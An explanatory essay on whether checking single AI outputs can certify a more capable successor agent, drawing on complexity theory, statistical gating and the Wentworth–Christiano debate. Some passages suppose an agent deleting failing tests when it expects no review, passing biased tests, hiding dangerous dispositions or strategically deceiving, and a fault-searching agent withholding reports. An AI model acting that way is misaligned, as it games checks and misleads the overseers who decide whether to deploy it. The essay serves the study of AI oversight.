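# Verifying one solution versus verifying a more capable successor agent

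## What counts as a solution, an agent and a successor

Verification, in computing, means checking that something meets a stated requirement. Builders of artificial intelligence (AI) sometimes need to check whether one piece of a system's work is right, such as whether a proof is valid or a program does its job. At other times they need to check whether a new, supposedly more capable system really is better than their current one across all the work they would give it. Whether the second check is just the first repeated many times has become a practical question, because AI systems now do a good part of the work of building other AI systems.

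Suppose a software company uses an AI agent, A, to fix bugs. Agent A reads a bug report, edits the code and returns a patch, which is a small set of changes to a program. Someone proposes replacing A with a newer agent, B. As a trial, B gets a report that the company's billing program crashes on 29 February, and it returns a six-line patch. An engineer runs a leap-day test, which failed before and now passes, and then runs the 400 older tests to see whether anything else broke. After two minutes she has decent grounds for believing that the patch fixes the bug, but hardly any for believing that B is better than A, because that claim covers every bug B will be given, including bugs in code that nobody has written yet.

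### The terms

The patch is an output, or solution, which is the finished product of an agent's work on one task. The tests are a verifier, a procedure that takes a task and an output and returns a verdict on whether the output is correct. A verifier can be a program or a person, and it can be wrong. The engineer's tests run the billing program on about 400 inputs, and a patch could pass them all and still charge a customer twice in a case that no test covers. So the tests don't fully establish that even one patch is correct. But the patch doesn't change, it has only one purpose, and the engineer can read all six lines of it.

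An agent is a system that produces outputs for many tasks. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) treats the whole agent, the trained model together with the code around it, as a single program *p* that computes an output or an action from an input. An agent is then a rule from inputs to outputs, or to probabilities of outputs if it has some randomness, as many real agents do. A is the incumbent, the agent now in use, and B is its proposed successor.

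To call B "better" we need a score. Moser and colleagues write $J(p)$ for the true quality of an agent *p* and count a successor *q* as an improvement when $J(q) > J(p)$. They deliberately don't assume that anyone can compute $J$. For a bug-fixing agent one natural choice is the share of bugs that it fixes properly in the long run:

$$J(B) = \sum_x D(x)\, v(x, B(x))$$

$x$ runs over possible bugs, $B(x)$ is the patch that B writes for bug $x$, and $v$ is 1 if that patch really fixes the bug and 0 if it doesn't. $D$ is the task distribution, which gives the probability that each kind of bug arises. Each $v$ in the sum depends on one output, while $J$ depends on the whole sum.

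Which agent performs better can depend on the distribution of tasks. Suppose A fixes 80% of display bugs and 60% of payment bugs, while B fixes 95% and 50%. If 90% of a company's bugs concern the display and the rest concern payments, B fixes 90.5% of them and A fixes 78%, but if 80% concern payments, B fixes only 59% to A's 64%. Companies rarely know their own distribution for next year. A task distribution is open when nobody can list the tasks or sample from them in advance, as with the bugs in next year's code, especially if B's patches make up part of that code.

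A disposition is what an agent would do under stated conditions, whether or not those conditions have ever occurred. For example, B might be disposed to delete a failing test when it can't fix the bug and has reason to expect that no one will read the patch. B could have this disposition today even if every patch it has written so far is honest and correct.

Certifying B means justifying a claim about B as a whole, and the gate is the procedure that accepts or rejects B as A's replacement. Moser and colleagues note that in current practice the gate may be a test suite, an automated reviewer or a reward model (a model that scores the work of other models). It has to stop and give an answer. They call a gate sound if it never accepts a successor that isn't an improvement, and complete if it never rejects one that is. Either property is trivial to get alone, since a gate that rejects everything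 is sound and a gate that accepts everything is complete. Because $J$ usually can't be measured directly, most real gates rely on a proxy score, a measurable substitute such as a benchmark result.

### Why checking is often cheaper than producing

Optimism about gates rests on the familiar fact that a single output is often easier to check than to produce. A Sudoku can take half an hour to solve and a minute to check. Finding the prime factors of 15,347 by trying the primes in order takes 27 divisions, but checking the answer, 103 × 149, takes one multiplication. For numbers hundreds of digits long, the multiplication is still almost instant, but no one has published a method for finding the factors in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer.

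Computer scientists describe this pattern with the class NP, which contains every yes-or-no question whose "yes" answers come with a certificate that a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" means in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Sudoku on boards of any size belongs to NP, and so does the question whether a number has a factor below some limit, though nobody has proved that any question in NP is harder to answer than to check. Quick checking depends on the certificate, which for a Sudoku is the filled-in grid, but it is much less obvious what the certificate would be for the claim "B is better than A".

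In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei extends the point from puzzles to work in general. He observes that a team of engineers may need years to write the code behind a site like Instagram, while a layperson can quickly check whether the site works. The example is weaker than it looks, because her check shows only that the site works in the conditions she has tried. She can see that photographs load, but not whether the site stores passwords safely or could handle ten times the traffic.

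Wei says the asymmetry isn't universal. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work to check as to do, and following somebody else's data-processing code can take as long as writing your own. Some things take far more work to check than to produce. Fact-checking every statement in an essay may take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a diet of only bison and broccoli in a few seconds, but finding out whether it is good for people in general would take years.

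The essay and the diet both take a lot of work to verify, but for different reasons, and a successor agent seems to have both problems. An essay contains many claims, though each may be easy to look up, and a year of patches from B is similar. The diet is a single short proposal, but it claims an effect on a whole population, some of it years away, so no single meal can confirm it. The claim that B will serve us better than A is more like the diet than the Sudoku.

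Checking can get easier if someone does work in advance. Wei's examples are an answer key for a mathematics competition and a good set of test cases for a coding problem, where reading the code would be tedious but running the tests is quick. The 400 tests in the billing example are this kind of advance work, and they help because the company knew which program it wanted to protect. An answer key for B would have to cover tasks that haven't come up yet.

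From this Wei draws what he calls verifier's law, that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He considers a task highly verifiable if people agree on what a good answer is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the check closely tracks real quality, and answers are easy to rank from better to worse. His evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks researchers have proposed, nearly all of which are easy to check. But he also says that a benchmark without most of these properties would struggle to become popular. The law may well be right, but the solved benchmarks are only modest support for it, because there are few hard-to-check tasks to compare them with.

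Wei's main example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes answers to a well-defined problem, scores them and keeps refining the best. One such problem is to find the smallest hexagon that will hold eleven hexagons of unit size. Wei remarks that this amounts to "overfitting" to a single problem, which is ordinarily a fault in machine learning but does no harm here because that problem is all anyone cares about. Overfitting does matter with a successor agent, because the company cares about how B handles the bugs that come after its trial. If B had overfitted to the trial, it would be a poor choice despite its excellent score.

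### Good's argument and the step it leaves out

The idea that machines might build their own successors goes back at least to the mathematician I. J. Good. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine "could design even better machines". Those machines could presumably do the same, and the result would be what Good called an intelligence explosion.

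Good's argument is about producing designs, but a process that improves generation after generation also has to tell which designs are improvements, or it will drift. A machine that produced a hundred candidate successors and chose badly among them could easily end up with something worse than itself. Good could reply that judging designs is also an intellectual activity, so the machine is by definition better at it than we are. That is fair, but a machine could be better than humans at judging successors and still be fairly bad at it, and small errors could add up over many generations. The reply also doesn't help the humans who have to decide whether to accept the new machine, because they can rely on the old machine's judgement only if they already have grounds to trust it.

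Optimists answer that recognising an improvement is a case of checking a solution. "Design an agent better than A" is a task, and B is a proposed solution. Solutions are generally easier to check than to find, so people who could never have built B should still be able to tell that it is better. If that holds at every step, they could oversee a long chain of successors, each more capable than the last. Wei's essay is about tasks and how to train for them, and it doesn't make this argument, but the asymmetry it describes is the premise the argument needs. The alignment researchers John Wentworth and Paul Christiano, among others, disagree about how far that asymmetry extends. Even someone who accepts it as a general tendency can doubt that it covers "design a better agent", which could be like designing a diet, where an answer is easier to propose than to check.

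### Who builds successors in late 2026

As far as anyone has disclosed, Good's machine doesn't exist. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND Corporation paper published in October, reports that several leading AI companies attribute a majority of their new code to AI, but that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. The loop Good had in mind is usually called "recursive self-improvement", though companies define the term differently. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reserves it for a process that needs no human intervention. AISI's *Technical primer* agrees with RAND about who does what. It reports that, at the end of November, agents wrote and ran code, carried out experiments and in some projects tested their own ideas, while people set the priorities and judged which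 ideas and results to pursue.

The companies' own figures are consistent with this. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026), its agents' estimated success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and only 25% for writing code for the systems that serve finished models. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026) relays OpenAI's caution that part of the rise may come from a change in which tasks researchers delegate. In the terms above, $D$ may have changed as well as the agents. Infobae also reports that OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with all the core ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September, but described developing some ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, in conversation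 with Codex, the company's coding agent.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent about eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year earlier, and guessed that AI assistance explained much of this. It also concluded that AI couldn't yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training, and warned that the acceleration might be confined to well-specified tasks. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) goes further on this last point. It argues that developers now train models directly on problems with automatically checkable answers, so progress on such problems is to be expected and needn't carry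 over to everything else that self-improvement requires.

The work people have kept for themselves is mostly judging. In its earlier report, of 6 September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) lists whether to scale, pause or deploy a system among the decisions still made by humans. If the optimists are right, the people who make these decisions have a demanding but familiar job, and could perhaps hand much of it to machines in time, as they have with much of the coding. They would need what theorists call a reduction, a method that answers one question by answering a manageable number of questions of another kind. The number has to be manageable because the engineer must decide about B now, from the patches she can check. With unlimited time, she could wait and check every patch that B ever writes. The question is whether enough answers to "is this patch right?" can add up to an answer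 to "is B better than A?"

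## Why a claim about an agent is a different kind of claim

An engineer who says "this patch is correct" and an engineer who says "B is better than A" both seem to be reporting the result of a check. But the two statements have different logical forms, and a company may well want to make others about B too. With $x$ for a bug, $y$ for a patch, and $v$ and $D$ as before, four of them are:

1. The patch claim. The patch $y$ fixes the bug $x$: $v(x, y) = 1$.
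2. The perfect-record claim. B fixes every bug: $v(x, B(x)) = 1$ for every $x$.
3. The comparison claim. B fixes a larger share of bugs than A does: $\sum_x D(x)\,v(x, B(x)) > \sum_x D(x)\,v(x, A(x))$.
4. The counterfactual claim. B would act acceptably under conditions that haven't arisen: for every condition $c$ in some set $C$, if $c$ held, B's action would be acceptable.

The claim about the patch is the only one that isn't about B. A correct patch would be just as correct if A had written it or if it had been produced by chance, so the engineer can check it without knowing anything about its author.

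The perfect-record claim covers every possible bug, so one bad patch refutes it, but good patches can't prove it unless they cover all of those bugs. The comparison claim compares two agents over a distribution of bugs. No single patch can settle it either way, since B could botch today's bug and still be the better agent. B could also be better than A and still be unacceptable. If B fixes twelve more bugs in every hundred than A does, but wipes the customer database once in ten thousand bugs, the comparison claim is true and nobody should install B. A company probably wants both the comparison claim and a claim that B will never cause any of a short list of disasters.

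For a program, the counterfactual claim is often just the perfect-record claim with the conditions treated as extra inputs. Some claims about what B *would* do can also be tested by checking an output. If the worry is that B deletes failing tests when it expects no one to read the patch, the engineer can mention in a bug report that no one will read the patch, run B on it and see whether it deletes the tests. This doesn't work for conditions she can't set up, or can't set up convincingly. B may be able to tell her staged report from a real one, and she can't test B on code that won't be written until next year.

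### A task where checking an output takes no effort

It would be natural to blame all this on the messiness of bugs. But the gap between outputs and agents remains when the task is as simple as a task can be. Suppose the task is to output 0, whatever the input. Checking an output means looking at one digit. Let the agents be Boolean circuits, which are networks of AND, OR and NOT gates that take in $n$ bits and return one. With three input bits, take

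$$A = x_1 \text{ AND } (x_2 \text{ OR } x_3)$$

$$B = (x_1 \text{ OR } x_2) \text{ AND } (\text{NOT } x_1 \text{ OR } x_3) \text{ AND } (\text{NOT } x_2 \text{ OR NOT } x_3)$$

There are only eight possible inputs, so we can write down everything these agents will ever do:

| Input | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's output | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
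| B's output | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A is right on five inputs and B on six. Neither is right on every input, but B is better if all inputs are equally likely. A trial on the input 010 alone would have favoured A, and if that input made up most of the work, A would be the better choice.

With 300 input bits, the table would need about $2 \times 10^{90}$ columns, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. So we need another way to tell whether a circuit outputs 0 on every input. The opposite question, whether it ever outputs 1, is the satisfiability problem for circuits. This problem is in NP because an input that produces a 1 is a certificate anyone can check by running the circuit. It is also NP-complete, which means we can translate any other problem in NP into it in polynomial time, so a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for all of them.

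The question about a perfect record is therefore *un*satisfiability, which belongs to coNP, the class of questions whose "no" answers have quickly checkable certificates. It is coNP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest questions in that class. A bad input quickly shows the engineer that a circuit has a fault, but nobody knows of a kind of short certificate that always exists when a circuit has none, and most complexity theorists doubt that there is one. So one bad input can certify that an agent has a fault, but there may be no short certificate that an agent has no faults.

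The comparison claim leads to the complexity class PP (probabilistic polynomial time). The answer to an NP problem is "yes" if at least one candidate certificate passes a quick check, whereas a PP problem requires more than half of them to pass. *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* (2020) defines PP using a hypothetical machine that tries many computations at once and answers "yes" if more of them accept than reject. The standard PP-complete problem is deciding whether a circuit outputs 1 on most of its inputs.

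We can turn "is B better than A?" into a question of that kind by joining the two circuits into one, with an extra input bit as a switch. When the switch is 0 the joint circuit gives A's output, and when it is 1 the joint circuit gives the opposite of B's. If A is wrong on $a$ inputs and B on $b$, the joint circuit outputs 1 on

$$a + (2^n - b)$$

of its $2^{n+1}$ inputs. That is more than half exactly when $a > b$, which is when B is better. For the small circuits above it is $3 + 8 - 2 = 9$ inputs out of 16.

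Comparing two circuits is therefore as hard as answering a majority question. To see why it is no easier, let A copy its first input bit, so that it is wrong on exactly half its inputs. Then B is better than A just when B outputs 1 on fewer than half its inputs, which means that B's negation outputs 1 on more than half. *MAJORITY-3SAT (and Related Problems) in Polynomial Time* (2021) notes that this "more than half" question is PP-complete for logical formulas in general. *The Complexity of Power-Index Comparison* (2008), which is about measuring voters' influence, proves that comparing two values of any function in a large family of counting functions is also PP-complete. The number of inputs that make a formula true is one of these functions, because a translation set out in *Bit-counting complexity classes* (2026) turns any NP-type question into a formula with exactly as many solutions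 as the question had certificates.

PP contains both NP and coNP. Seinosuke Toda proved that a fast method for PP questions would also give fast answers to questions that stack quantifiers, such as whether there is a design that, for every attack, has some defence. This is a little surprising, because "B is right more often than A" sounds like a weaker claim than "B is always right". The exact comparison is so hard because it can depend on a single input out of $2^{300}$.

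No company choosing a bug-fixing agent cares about a difference that small. If the engineer only needs an estimate to within about a percentage point, she can run both circuits on random inputs and compare their error rates. The number of inputs she needs depends on the margin she wants, not on the number of possible inputs. So the PP result matters little when a rough estimate is enough.

The coNP result is more troubling because random sampling will almost never find a single bad input among $2^{300}$, and an attacker who knew that input could use it at any time.

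Both results concern arbitrary circuits, and restricting the circuit's form can make a question easier. *MAJORITY-3SAT* shows that the "more than half" question has a fast method for formulas like B's above, made of bracketed ORs joined by ANDs, as long as each bracket holds at most three variables. If brackets can hold four, the question is NP-complete. A builder who kept to a convenient form could therefore hand over something much easier to judge. Real agents don't come in such a form, and for programs with no limit on running time, some questions have no general method.

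### The argument that a successor is one more solution

Laid out premise by premise, the optimists' argument is:

1. Designing a successor to A is a task.
2. B is one output of that task.
3. Outputs are easier to check than to produce.
4. So B is easier to check than to build.

Some people's plans depend on something close to this. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, the researcher Jan Leike proposes automating most of the work of alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) so that humans can focus on evaluating the results, which he claims is "a lot easier". *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) describes a plan in which developers build agents that can do experimental alignment work, then confirm that these agents aren't covertly pursuing their own aims. The agents then help write a safety case for each new generation of agents, which is an argument,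 supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use.

Designing a successor is a task, but it may not be one that anybody can state precisely. John Wentworth gives the example of buying a fridge. He can't write down a test that a fridge would pass if and only if it was the best one for him by his own long-term values. He also wouldn't know how to check a supposed proof that a fridge was the best, because he couldn't tell whether the proof had his values right. A commenter objected that this has little to do with computational difficulty, since choosing a fridge isn't a well-defined computation. That seems correct, and it further weakens the case for optimism about verifying a successor. "Fixes more bugs" is fairly easy to define, but "serves the company better" is hard to define in much the same way as "the best fridge for me."

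It is also fair to call B an output. A trained agent is a large file, and its makers can hand it over as they would a patch. Write $x^*$ for the task "design an agent better than A", and $v^*$ for the verifier that this task calls for. Then

$$v^*(x^*, B) = 1 \quad \text{exactly when} \quad J(B) > J(A)$$

The left side has the form of a patch claim, with one task, one output and one verdict. The right side is the comparison claim, which sums over every bug that might arise. Calling B a single output changes the notation but doesn't reduce what the engineer has to find out.

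The remaining premise, that outputs are easier to check than to produce, is false as a general rule. One counterexample is the task of building a circuit that always outputs 0. Building one is easy, since you can just wire the output to 0, but checking whether an arbitrary circuit always outputs 0 is coNP-complete. The premise does hold for many tasks whose solutions can be checked quickly, such as Sudoku. To apply it to successors, though, we would need a $v^*$ that tests a whole agent quickly and reliably. The company doesn't have such a test, and it wouldn't need the argument if it did.

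Even where checking is easier than designing, it can still be too hard. *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* also covers problems in which a circuit's inputs fall into two groups, which can be thought of as the bits of a design and the bits of a task. Deciding whether some design succeeds on most tasks is complete for $\text{NP}^{\text{PP}}$, the class of questions that would be in NP if one could get instant answers to PP questions. Deciding whether a *given* design succeeds on most tasks is only a PP question. So checking a design is, as far as anyone knows, easier than finding one, but an exact check is still infeasible in the worst case. B could therefore be easier to check than to build and still be too hard for the engineer to check in practice.

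In a better version of the argument, the builder has to supply evidence along with B. The engineer could then reject any agent whose evidence she can't follow. This would make her job manageable by making the builder's job harder, because the builder would have to find an agent that is good and can be shown to be good. It is an open question whether such agents exist at a level of ability anyone would want, and complexity theory doesn't settle it.

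### Wentworth and Christiano

In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, Wentworth disputes the premise that verification is generally easier than generation. He thinks people get this intuition from working on problems in NP, where solutions are easy to verify by definition, and that these problems support only the much weaker conclusion that verification is easier than generation *when verification is easy*. His counterexample is the task of writing a program that eventually halts. Writing one is trivial, but no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it halts.

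The first reply beneath the post compares this to asking for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Judging a pile of 6.0000001 inches would take very precise instruments, but the customer can ask for a taller one instead, and the maker can play safe with a twelve-inch pile. Similarly, she can send back a program if she can't see that it halts. For successors, the equivalent policy is to refuse any agent whose merits aren't plain. This is sensible, and it might give us a sound gate, but perhaps a very incomplete one. A twelve-inch pile of sand is easy to make, but nobody yet knows how to make a bug-fixing agent that is as plainly safe as a circuit wired to 0 is plainly correct, so the company might send back every candidate.

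A defender of the post answered that the main trouble is having to cover every possible input, not borderline cases, and that checking gets harder still when an adversary is looking for a case that will fool the checker. The defender argued that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every mistake. The critic replied that delegation requires only a meaningful chance of catching any given fraud. He added that although it is very hard to tell whether code has a security hole, it is usually easy to confirm a correct report of one, and other AI systems could search for them.

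The circuit example supports both sides. Faults have certificates, so a second agent that looks for B's faults could help the engineer a great deal even if she doesn't trust it, because she can confirm each report herself. But another commenter asked what happens when the reports stop. B may have no more faults, or the searcher may have failed to find them or chosen not to report them. The critic's evidence was a contest for writing malicious code that looks innocent. He found the entries fairly easy to recognise once someone had pointed out the trick. That is decent evidence that people can follow an accurate explanation of a fault, but not much evidence about faults that no one points out.

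In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, a response to the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, Christiano claims that verification is much easier than generation in virtually every field of research and development. One example from the discussion of that post is a graphics chip, which is far easier to test than to build. A chip is a better example than a Sudoku because it has to work on a huge range of inputs, as an agent does. But testing can miss faults, as it did when Intel sold Pentium chips in the 1990s that got a tiny fraction of divisions wrong. In a 2022 exchange with Christiano, Wentworth argued that checking is much easier in mathematics and physics because those fields have robust definitions of the things they study, and that alignment doesn't have them yet. Christiano replied that even a robust definition is much easier to recognise than to come up with. He accepts that recognising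 good work isn't always trivial, but denies that this makes it as hard as producing the work.

Wentworth later guessed, in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, that this disagreement explains most of the others between them. He believes that if he looked closely at almost any object in his house, he would find flaws that he hadn't noticed and would gladly have paid to avoid. Manufacturers have little reason to fix flaws that buyers don't see, and he expects the same to happen when people delegate alignment work to AI. Several commenters thought he had changed the subject. They pointed out that a buyer can tell whether a chair is comfortable without being able to make one, and that Christiano's claim was that checking is *easier*, which doesn't mean that it is easy. One of them said that Christiano regards hiring as a genuinely hard verification problem. (Another, under the same post,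 noted that he had withdrawn from public debate on AI safety after joining the US government, so his published writing may lag behind his views.)

Hiring is probably the closest everyday parallel to accepting a successor. An employer has to judge a person's future work from a few samples of past work, and candidates know which samples the employer will look at. Employers are bad at this, but they manage well enough to keep most firms running, partly because they can dismiss unsuitable hires. This supports Christiano's view as long as a bad choice of successor is as easy to reverse as a bad hire.

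Wentworth's narrower claim, which doesn't depend on household goods, is that if a system has even one property that is both necessary for our survival and hard to verify, the difficulty of verifying it prevents us from outsourcing the system's alignment. His candidates include strategic deception and whether the system builds a "child AI". Even if the company's test suite measured B's patches perfectly, the gate would be unsound if B had a dangerous disposition that the suite couldn't detect. A commenter replied that "strategic deception" covers many behaviours, some of which people can detect, and that catching those would help developers estimate how often their training methods produce the rest. This could lower the risk considerably, but it wouldn't rule out the kinds of deception that nobody can detect.

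Another commenter defended delegation without relying on easy verification. The commenter imagined that we have AI systems twice as smart as we are and must align systems four times as smart. If we failed to align the first systems, more research by humans alone probably won't save us, and if we succeeded, we are better off with their help. The commenter explicitly takes the pace of AI progress as fixed, so the argument ignores the option of not building the smarter systems. It also relies on trusting A instead of checking B. That may be reasonable if people have used A for years and know its habits, but a company that has just accepted A based on a short trial gains very little from A's approval of B.

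If Christiano is right, people who couldn't have built B can still judge it usefully with explanations, experiments and other agents, though they will sometimes be wrong. If Wentworth is right, the quality of their judgement depends on the hardest property they need to check, and being good at checking patches won't make up for being bad at checking that property. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, suggests that the answer varies with the type of work. He is most optimistic about research that people can evaluate through experiments or formal methods, and he hopes that doing plenty of it would help with conceptual research, which is harder to judge. By that standard, the comparison claim about B is one of the more promising to verify, because an engineer with enough bugs and time can test it by experiment.

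## When checks on single outputs add up to a verdict on an agent

An engineer can test the comparison claim by experiment, and checks on single patches add up to a verdict on B, if four conditions hold: bugs arrive from a fixed distribution, she can draw fresh ones at random, her verifier judges every patch correctly, and she only wants to know which agent does better on average. The number of patches she needs depends on how small an improvement she wants to detect and how many candidates she expects to test after B.

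### The paired test

The engineer gives each bug to both A and B and records the difference between their scores, which is 1 if only B fixes it, −1 if only A does, and 0 if both succeed or both fail. Because both agents get the same bugs, neither can score higher by drawing easier ones. She wants to know the average difference over the whole distribution, $\mu = J(B) - J(A)$, but has only $\bar X$, the average over the $n$ bugs in her sample.

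Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent quantities, limits how far $\bar X$ is likely to stray above $\mu$. For differences between −1 and 1 it gives

$$P(\bar X \ge \mu + t) \le e^{-nt^2/2}$$

If B is no better than A, then $\mu$ is zero or less, so the chance that $\bar X$ reaches $t$ is at most $e^{-nt^2/2}$. Suppose the engineer will tolerate a probability $\alpha$ of accepting a B that is no improvement. Setting $e^{-nt^2/2}$ equal to $\alpha$ and solving for $t$ gives her rule, which is to accept B if

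$$\bar X > \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\alpha)}{n}}$$

With 1,000 bugs and $\alpha$ at 5%, B's success rate has to beat A's by more than 7.7 percentage points.

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, build a gate for self-improving systems around tests of this kind. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a hypothetical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful, and their gate asks for statistical evidence instead of the proof. They also work out how many paired tasks are enough if the engineer wants at most a probability $\beta$ of missing a real gain of size $\mu$:

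$$n > \frac{2}{\mu^2}\left(\sqrt{\ln(1/\alpha)} + \sqrt{\ln(1/\beta)}\right)^2$$

With both error rates at 5%, about 9,600 paired bugs are enough to detect a 5-point gain, and about 240,000 are enough to detect a 1-point gain.

Sharper tests need far fewer bugs. Hoeffding's inequality allows for the widest possible spread of scores, whereas two versions of an agent usually agree on most tasks. Suppose B alone fixes 10% of the bugs and A alone fixes 5%. An exact test can ignore the bugs on which they agree and calculate how likely B would be to win at least as many of the rest if a fair coin decided each one. By the usual approximation, roughly 650 bugs in total would then be enough to detect B's 5-point gain. With the same amount of disagreement, detecting a 1-point gain would still take about 16,000.

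A larger sample doesn't correct for a biased verifier. Suppose A fixes 62% of bugs and B fixes 60%, but the company's tests wrongly pass 10% of A's bad patches and 25% of B's, perhaps because B's training rewarded it for passing similar tests. A's measured score is then 65.8% and B's is 70%. Testing both on more bugs would make the engineer more confident that B is better, even though A fixes more bugs.

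Testing B mainly on the bugs that A failed to fix would also be a mistake, though these bugs are probably why the company wanted a new agent. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that respond to their failures by rewriting their own prompts, tools and surrounding code while the underlying model stays fixed. It splits the change in average score into gains on tasks the old version failed and changes on tasks it had solved. If A fixes 80% of bugs and B fixes a quarter of the rest, B gains 5 points. But if B also fails on one in sixteen of the bugs that A could fix, it loses those 5 points.

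Even a sound verdict covers only what the engineer tested. Wu and colleagues distinguish a trained model from the procedure that trained it. If B passes, she has evidence about B, but not about the next agent the same procedure would produce.

### Many candidates, one error budget

If the company tests every candidate at $\alpha = 5\%$, its chance of wrongly accepting at least one grows with each test. After 40 independent tests of candidates that are no better than the incumbent, that chance is $1 - 0.95^{40}$, or 87%. An automated system could easily propose 40 candidates in a week.

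Wu and colleagues therefore fix a budget $\delta$ for the whole sequence and give the $k$-th candidate only a part of it:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{\delta}{k(k+1)}$$

Since $\frac{1}{k(k+1)} = \frac{1}{k} - \frac{1}{k+1}$, these parts never add up to more than $\delta$, however many candidates there are. With a budget of 5%, the first candidate is tested at 2.5%, the second at 0.83% and the tenth at about 0.045%.

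Their main theorem is that the chance of *ever* accepting a non-improvement is then at most $\delta$. Given everything that has happened so far, the chance that candidate $k$ is no improvement and still passes is at most $\alpha_k$. The chance that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their chances, even if the events are dependent, so the tests needn't be independent. Candidate $k$ can even exploit all the earlier results, as long as the company freezes it before drawing the tasks used to test it. If the score and the task distribution also stay the same, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$ every accepted successor is better than the one before.

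This makes the gate sound with high probability over its whole life, a guarantee most test suites lack. The theorem doesn't make the gate complete, and it holds only if a failed test still uses up its share of the budget, nobody extends a fixed-size test after seeing a disappointing result, and the candidates can't alter the evaluator.

The number of paired tasks needed grows fairly slowly with the smaller shares. Detecting a 5-point gain, with $\beta$ still at 5%, takes about 10,700 tasks for the first candidate, 16,200 for the tenth and 21,800 for the hundredth, by the Hoeffding bound.

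### How the budget performed in experiments

Wu and colleagues first tried their gate on a problem small enough to know the right answers. A setting for a numerical integration method stood in for the agent, and its score was the share of 36 integrals it computed to within a given error. In each of 40 rounds, a proposer suggested a new setting, and the gate compared it with the current one on eight randomly drawn integrals. One policy adopted any candidate that did better on those eight. The certificate policy used the eight as a screen, then tested any candidate that passed with up to 1,024 further draws.

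Over 2,000 runs, screening alone accepted at least one non-improvement in 76.5% of runs, while the certificate policy never did. The certificate policy also finished with a slightly better average score (77.7% against 75.8%), but it used about 8.9 times as many evaluations. These results are good evidence that eight tasks are too few, but not for the shrinking budget, because a policy that ran the same confirmation at a flat 5% for every candidate also made no errors and used slightly fewer evaluations. When the integrals had to be more accurate, even screening alone made no mistakes, so the extra evaluations had no benefit.

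In their other demonstration, they trained an image classifier on ImageNet-100, a benchmark with 100 image categories. In each round, they trained three copies of the current model further at different learning rates, chose the copy that did best on development images, and compared it with its parent on 25,000 random draws from a separate confirmation pool. The first candidate gained 11.7 points on the development images and 11.9 on the confirmation draws, so it replaced the original. The second gained 0.43 points on the development images but did not pass the gate, because on the confirmation draws there were 401 that only the candidate got right and 405 that only its parent got right.

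Given how much the models disagreed, the test had roughly a 90% chance of detecting a real gain of 0.43 points. The most likely explanation is that the copy that scored best of the three did so partly by luck. On another 12,804 images that nobody had used for selection, its advantage was only 0.04 points, which shows why confirmation needs fresh data. However, this was a single run with two candidates, and the authors point out that an ordinary 5% test would have made the same two decisions.

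### What a strict gate turns away

The budget reduced errors in simulations where many of the candidates had small effects or none. Per-test confirmation at 5% made at least one false acceptance in 3.4% to 4.0% of runs, and the budgeted version did so in 0.15% to 0.2%. But nearly all the errors it avoided were swaps that made no difference. In one setting with modest gains available, the budgeted version accepted an average of 0.32 real improvements per run, compared with 1.30 for per-test confirmation. A company using the budget would have given up three quarters of its real improvements, mostly to avoid harmless changes. This loss is partly due to the particular test that Wu and colleagues used. But they calculate that by the tenth candidate, with 512 observations as noisy as theirs, no valid test could detect a 10-point gain more than 14.6% of the time.

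Cai and colleagues found a similar problem with real coding agents. On DS-1000, a benchmark of data-science programming tasks, they generated 288 proposed changes to an agent's harness and judged each one on 48 validation tasks. Only two passed. When they ran all the candidates repeatedly on other tasks, between 26% and 39% appeared to meet the target for improvement, depending on how the agent had generated them (the margins of error are wide). They tested one rejected candidate further and concluded that it was better than the incumbent by at least 5.6 points on those tasks. As far as anyone can tell, the 48-task check accepted nothing bad, but it was very incomplete because 48 tasks don't provide enough evidence.

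They also prove that the problem gets worse as agents get better. If A already scores 99%, no successor can gain more than one percentage point. Whatever procedure the company uses, the expected number of evaluations needed to tell a gain from a loss grows, in the worst case, at least in inverse proportion to the room left for improvement.

Wu and colleagues also show that if each test can yield only limited evidence, a gate like theirs will almost surely accept only finitely many successors. For tests of 512 observations, their upper limit on the expected number is astronomically large, so it doesn't help predict when a real process would stall. Still, a company can't count on an endless chain of certified improvements unless it keeps collecting more evidence per test or changes the terms of the guarantee.

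### Approving anything that is no worse

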